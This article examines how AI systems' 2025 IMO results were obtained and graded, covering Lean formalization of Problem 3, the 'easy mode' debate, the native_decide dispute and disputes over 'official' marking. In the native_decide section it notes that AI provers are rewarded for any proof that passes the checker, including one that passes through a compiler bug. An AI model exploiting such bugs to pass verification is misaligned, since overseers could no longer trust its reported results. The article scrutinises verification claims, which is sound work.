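The marking is also less certain than in the official evaluation. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the proofs without knowing which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. Nine of DeepSeek's 30 points were partial credit on three incomplete solutions, which take the most judgment to grade. DeepSeek would have missed gold if a human coordinator had given it two points fewer.

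Still, these tests give readers specific figures to examine. The price of a Claude Fable 5 run differed threefold between Das and Cline, for example, and a reader can ask how many attempts each price covers. Nobody outside the companies knows the price of the July 2025 runs.

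## Human help with formalization, and who checked the proofs

Harmonic's and ByteDance's systems prove theorems in Lean, so someone had to translate the exam questions into Lean first. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models took the questions in English, but someone had to read and grade their proofs.

### How Aristotle solved Problem 3

Problem 3 concerns functions that map each positive integer to a positive integer. Such a function f is "bonza", a word invented for the problem, if f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a) for all positive integers a and b. Students had to find the smallest real number c such that f(n) ≤ cn for every bonza function f and every positive integer n. The answer is 4.

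People at Harmonic translated the question into Lean by hand. The company writes in *Aristotle* that this was the only human formalization step in its test. A separate language model, which had basic tools for mathematical programming, proposed the answer. With the answer filled in, a Lean statement of the problem looks roughly like this (a simplified illustration, not Harmonic's own file):

```
theorem problem_3 :
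    IsLeast {c : ℝ | ∀ f : ℕ+ → ℕ+,
      (∀ a b : ℕ+, (f a : ℤ) ∣ (b : ℤ)^(a : ℕ) - (f b : ℤ)^(f a : ℕ)) →
      ∀ n : ℕ+, (f n : ℝ) ≤ c * n} 4 := by
  sorry
```

The braces enclose the set of all numbers c that work, and `IsLeast` with the 4 at the end means that 4 is the smallest of them. The prover must replace `sorry` with a proof.

One half of that proof shows that no constant smaller than 4 works, which takes only one example. The example is the function f that equals 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This function is bonza, and f(4) = 4 × 4.

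Showing that 4 works for every bonza function is harder. A common approach is to look at the primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1. If there are infinitely many, f(n) must always equal n. If there are only finitely many, 2 is the only possible such prime, and every value of f is a power of 2. In that case f(3) = 1, so f(n) must divide 3^n − 1, and counting the factors of 2 in that number shows that f(n) is at most 4n.

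Early in its work, Aristotle began to describe bonza functions using the same set of primes. It later defined the set in Lean and used it to prove several lemmas. Harmonic presents this as evidence that Aristotle can introduce useful ideas of its own, since the problem does not mention the set. Aristotle also translated its own lemmas into Lean.

### Was this "easy mode"?

After Harmonic's broadcast, Myers asked in Meiburg's forum thread whether the company had presented the problems "in easy mode, with the answer included". A prover given the answer 4 doesn't spend effort trying to prove 3 or 5. Myers had published his own Lean versions, announced in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), with one blank for the answer and another for the proof. Some forum members call this "hard mode", and others call it standard because the students also have to find the answer. All five problems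 outside geometry asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Myers's question applied to each of the four that Aristotle proved with its Lean search.

Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, replied that the prover received "just the final answer" from the separate system and none of its reasoning. He said the company had nothing more to share about how that system worked.

If so, "easy mode" fairly describes the prover's task but not the combined task of Harmonic's programs, since no person told them that the answer was 4. DeepMind had divided the work in a similar way in 2024, and Jason Rute wrote on the forum that this had set a standard and that people would quickly criticize a system that did not find its own answers.

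Harmonic refers to "solution candidates" but does not say how many there were or who chose between them. Aristotle's search can try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, so it could have rejected wrong candidates without human help. If a mathematician at Harmonic chose instead, that would be a second kind of human help, which would be valuable for some problems.

Finding the answer was probably only a small part of the difficulty of Problem 3. A short computer search could find the example with f(4) = 16, but it would still be necessary to prove that f(n) never exceeds 4n for any bonza function. The answer would matter more for Problem 6, which Aristotle did not solve and which Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, described as having an unexpected answer.

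### Why there was no shared Lean version

Two correct translations of a question can differ in difficulty. Problem 1, for example, is about lines that pass through points of a grid. A translator can describe lines in the plane, as Myers did, or restate the problem using only whole numbers. Ralph Furman, another forum member, wondered whether whole-number versions would be easier for an AI system to solve. Before the contest, Kevin Buzzard had worried in Jiang's thread that a company writing its own statements could privately try several until its system made progress on one. There is no evidence that Harmonic or ByteDance did this, but a common set of statements would have ruled it out.

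Myers published his version on 16 July, the day of the second exam. He warned that if several companies reported Lean results without using the same version, they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". Rute knew of only one group that had publicly said it would take part, Numina, which develops Lean provers, and he doubted that it would use Myers's files. Harmonic wrote its own statements. ByteDance apparently did too, since Myers asked both companies why they had prepared their own instead of having the IMO provide them.

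Achim said there had been no official AI competition, and therefore no official Lean statements. He suggested that the IMO could organise this the following year. Myers agreed that the tests were not a competition, but believed the IMO had been ready to supply Lean versions to any company that wanted them. The chief coordinator had asked him about providing them at the start of the event. Myers wrote that the conclusion a few days later was that all the companies wanted the problems only in English.

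OpenAI's account supports Myers. In a post preserved in the forum thread *gdm claims gold medal* (Thaman, 2025), Noam Brown described the Lean invitation OpenAI had declined as an offer to provide Lean versions of the problems immediately after the contest. So the IMO made the offer to at least one company, although it is unclear whether Harmonic received it. Achim is right that no official version existed, but the lack of a competition does not explain why. Harmonic and ByteDance could also have agreed on a version between themselves, or used the one Myers had put online.

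### DeepMind's examples and hints

OpenAI's and DeepMind's models worked from the official English text, so nobody had to formalize the problems for them. The models had to find the answers and prove them in the same piece of work, as the students did.

DeepMind helped its model in a different way, by giving it the collection of good solutions and the general hints that Luong and Lockhart disclosed. Brown said OpenAI's model used no retrieval, meaning it did not look up documents while it worked. His post appears in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

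Mowshowitz thought DeepMind gave Gemini only minor help, far less than the specialised preparation contestants get. This seems right as far as training goes, since every serious contestant studies old solutions and gets advice from coaches. But contestants cannot take the solutions into the exam. DeepMind's wording does not make clear whether Gemini could consult the collection while solving the 2025 problems, which would be more like an open-book test.

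The content of the hints also matters, because advice to try small cases first would apply to almost any problem, while advice to use induction on Problem 1 would give away part of the solution. DeepMind called its hints general, but did not reproduce them in the announcement or say when it wrote them. The timing matters because hints fixed before the exam could not have been tailored to the 2025 problems.

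### The `native_decide` dispute

When Harmonic released its proofs, it wrote that they "critically did not require human checking" because Lean had verified them formally. Within a day, members of the Lean forum had found an exception to this claim.

The exception was a command called `native_decide`. Normally Lean's kernel works through a calculation one logical step at a time. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the result using an extra axiom. This is much faster, but anyone who relies on the proof must trust the compiler as well as the kernel, and the compiler is a far larger program with more room for bugs.

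The risk is real for AI systems because training rewards them for any proof that passes the check, including one that passes because of a bug. Myers had pointed out before the contest that AI systems can discover such bugs. Niels Voss, another forum member, argued that the extra axiom deserves no more trust than `sorry` when someone might be trying to cheat. He was willing to accept Harmonic's proofs if a trivial edit could remove the axiom.

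Alex Meiburg, who contributed to Aristotle, counted the uses. Harmonic had published two proofs of Problem 4.

| Proof | Uses of `native_decide` | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 3 | 1 | That 8 has exactly three factors of 2 |
| Problem 4, first proof | 4 | That the set {1, 2, 3} has at least three elements, and three facts that involve sorting a set |
| Problem 4, second proof | 11 | Ten facts about how often a prime divides a number, and one prime factorization |

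The fact about 8 is probably part of counting the factors of 2 in 3^n − 1, since 3² − 1 = 8. A student would not bother to justify it, but Meiburg found that a trivial edit could remove only the use about {1, 2, 3}. The kernel cannot directly calculate with the other operations as Lean's library defines them, so someone would have to write a short proof for each.

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, reviewed the uses and thought they were correct, but agreed with the others that AI-generated proofs should not contain the command. Two of the calculations also triggered an error while running. Bhavik Mehta and Myers traced such errors to Harmonic's statement of Problem 4, which takes items from a list without first checking that the list is long enough. When an item is missing, Lean reports an error and substitutes a default value. Morrison wrote that the results were still true, but that this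 was "not reassuring".

Myers accepted that `native_decide` is useful while someone is still working on a proof, but he objected to leaving it in the final version. He argued that if a proof needs a person like Morrison to review it, it has the status of an informal solution, however much of it is in Lean.

Achim defended the command as very powerful. He said Harmonic rarely found errors in it, reported those it did find, and updated Aristotle to avoid them. He added that the company could turn the command off for any run "with little reduction in performance".

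That last point weakens his case. If Aristotle could do nearly as well without the command, Harmonic could have rerun Problems 3 and 4 and published proofs that nobody needed to review. There is no real reason to doubt the proofs, since the disputed facts are elementary and an expert has looked at them. But the claim that the proofs needed no human checking was wrong for these two problems by the Lean community's usual standard.

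Mehta also found two faults in how Harmonic published its files. The theorems in the question-only files did not match those in the proof files. And the standard command for checking the whole collection skipped all the solutions, so it could succeed without testing a single proof. Both faults make it harder for an outsider to confirm what Aristotle proved, though neither makes a proof wrong.

### The geometry problem

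Harmonic solved Problem 2 with Yuclid, a separate program that works outside Lean. Yuclid starts from a diagram with numerical coordinates and looks for geometric rules that appear to hold in it, such as those about pairs of similar triangles. It then tries to prove logically that they hold, partly by solving systems of equations for angles and lengths.

Myers did not accept this type of solution as fully formal either. Such programs often read facts about the arrangement of the points from the diagram, such as which side of a line a point lies on, without proving them. He gave AlphaGeometry's 2024 solution as an example, and Yuclid takes a similar approach.

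Harmonic's descriptions are not fully consistent about whether Lean verified the geometry solution. The company said in its press release that Lean verifies every solution Aristotle generates, but in its technical report it promises only "machine-verified solutions" for geometry. However, the report's bibliography describes the published files as Lean proofs of Problems 1 to 5, which would include Problem 2, the geometry problem. Perhaps Harmonic converted Yuclid's solution into Lean afterwards. If so, Myers's objection would apply to how Aristotle found the solution, but not to the final proof.

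### Who marked the prose proofs

Alexander Wei said three former IMO medallists had independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs, and that OpenAI finalized the scores only once all three agreed. He did not name them or say whether they worked for the company, which employs many former contestants. "Independently" seems to mean that they worked separately from one another. Myers thought none of the 91 coordinators at the contest had assessed the proofs.

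The medallists could presumably tell whether a proof was correct, but they did not have the IMO's marking schemes, which are confidential. Coordinators try each problem themselves, then write its marking scheme before they see any students' work. The scheme for Problem 3 was so strict that Chen several times had to ask the head of his marking group to confirm it to a team leader.

A complete proof gets 7 points under any marking scheme, so the choice of scheme matters only if OpenAI's proofs had gaps. But OpenAI's model scored 35, exactly the gold threshold, so losing one point would have put it below gold. The proofs were also hard to read. One forum member could not understand them and thought the score would depend on how charitable the marker was. However, OpenAI published the proofs in full, so mathematicians could check them, and Epoch AI's favourable assessment is better evidence than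 the unnamed panel's.

DeepMind had a stronger claim that its marking was independent. Luong and Lockhart wrote that IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified" Gemini's solutions, using the same criteria as for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points in the same announcement and said IMO graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow.

### The dispute over "official" grading

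*IMO 2025*, a post by a grader, objected to this language the next day. It called claims that the solutions had been "officially graded" "misrepresentations at best", because asking a couple of coordinators for their opinion is very different from marking through channels that everyone in charge of the problems and the coordination has endorsed. Another coordinator supported the post's account of the closing party, describing company representatives who walked around with laptops and asked for marking on the spot, presumably to publish quickly. This coordinator added that proper marking also requires the confidential scheme and discussion with other coordinators, which a quick reading at a party would not provide.

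These accounts do not necessarily contradict Dolinar's. Demis Hassabis's explanation of why DeepMind had not announced on Friday suggests that the company already had a result before Saturday's party. The people with laptops may have wanted a second opinion or been finishing a less orderly process than the announcement implied. The grader did not name the company these people worked for, and may not have known about every arrangement the IMO's leadership had made.

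ByteDance Seed reported an IMO-certified score that included 2 out of 7 points for Problem 1. Lean cannot award partial credit, which suggests that a person graded the unfinished solution.

The score was therefore official in the sense that the IMO's president endorsed it, but the word is misleading if it suggests that Gemini's solutions went through the full process used for students' scripts. Neither DeepMind nor Dolinar said how many coordinators read the solutions or how they settled the marks. The IMO could have ended much of the argument by publishing a short description of the procedure.

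### What the IMO certified

In the closing-day statement of 19 July, before DeepMind announced anything, Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods" behind the AI results, including how much compute was used, whether humans were involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. The IMO could say only that a correct proof is valid, whoever or whatever produced it. DeepMind included the same limit in a note at the end of its announcement.

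Even the best marking could not show how a company had arrived at its proof. A coordinator who read Gemini's solution to Problem 3 could not tell whether it was the model's only attempt or one that an employee had picked from a hundred. Before the contest, Myers had proposed that an AI system that makes several attempts should choose for itself which to submit, with a limit on how much the coordinators have to read. Wei said OpenAI's model had done something similar on Problem 6, where it "knew" that it had no correct solution. But the IMO had no part in OpenAI's test, and Wei did not explain the set-up in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether a person had any role in that decision.
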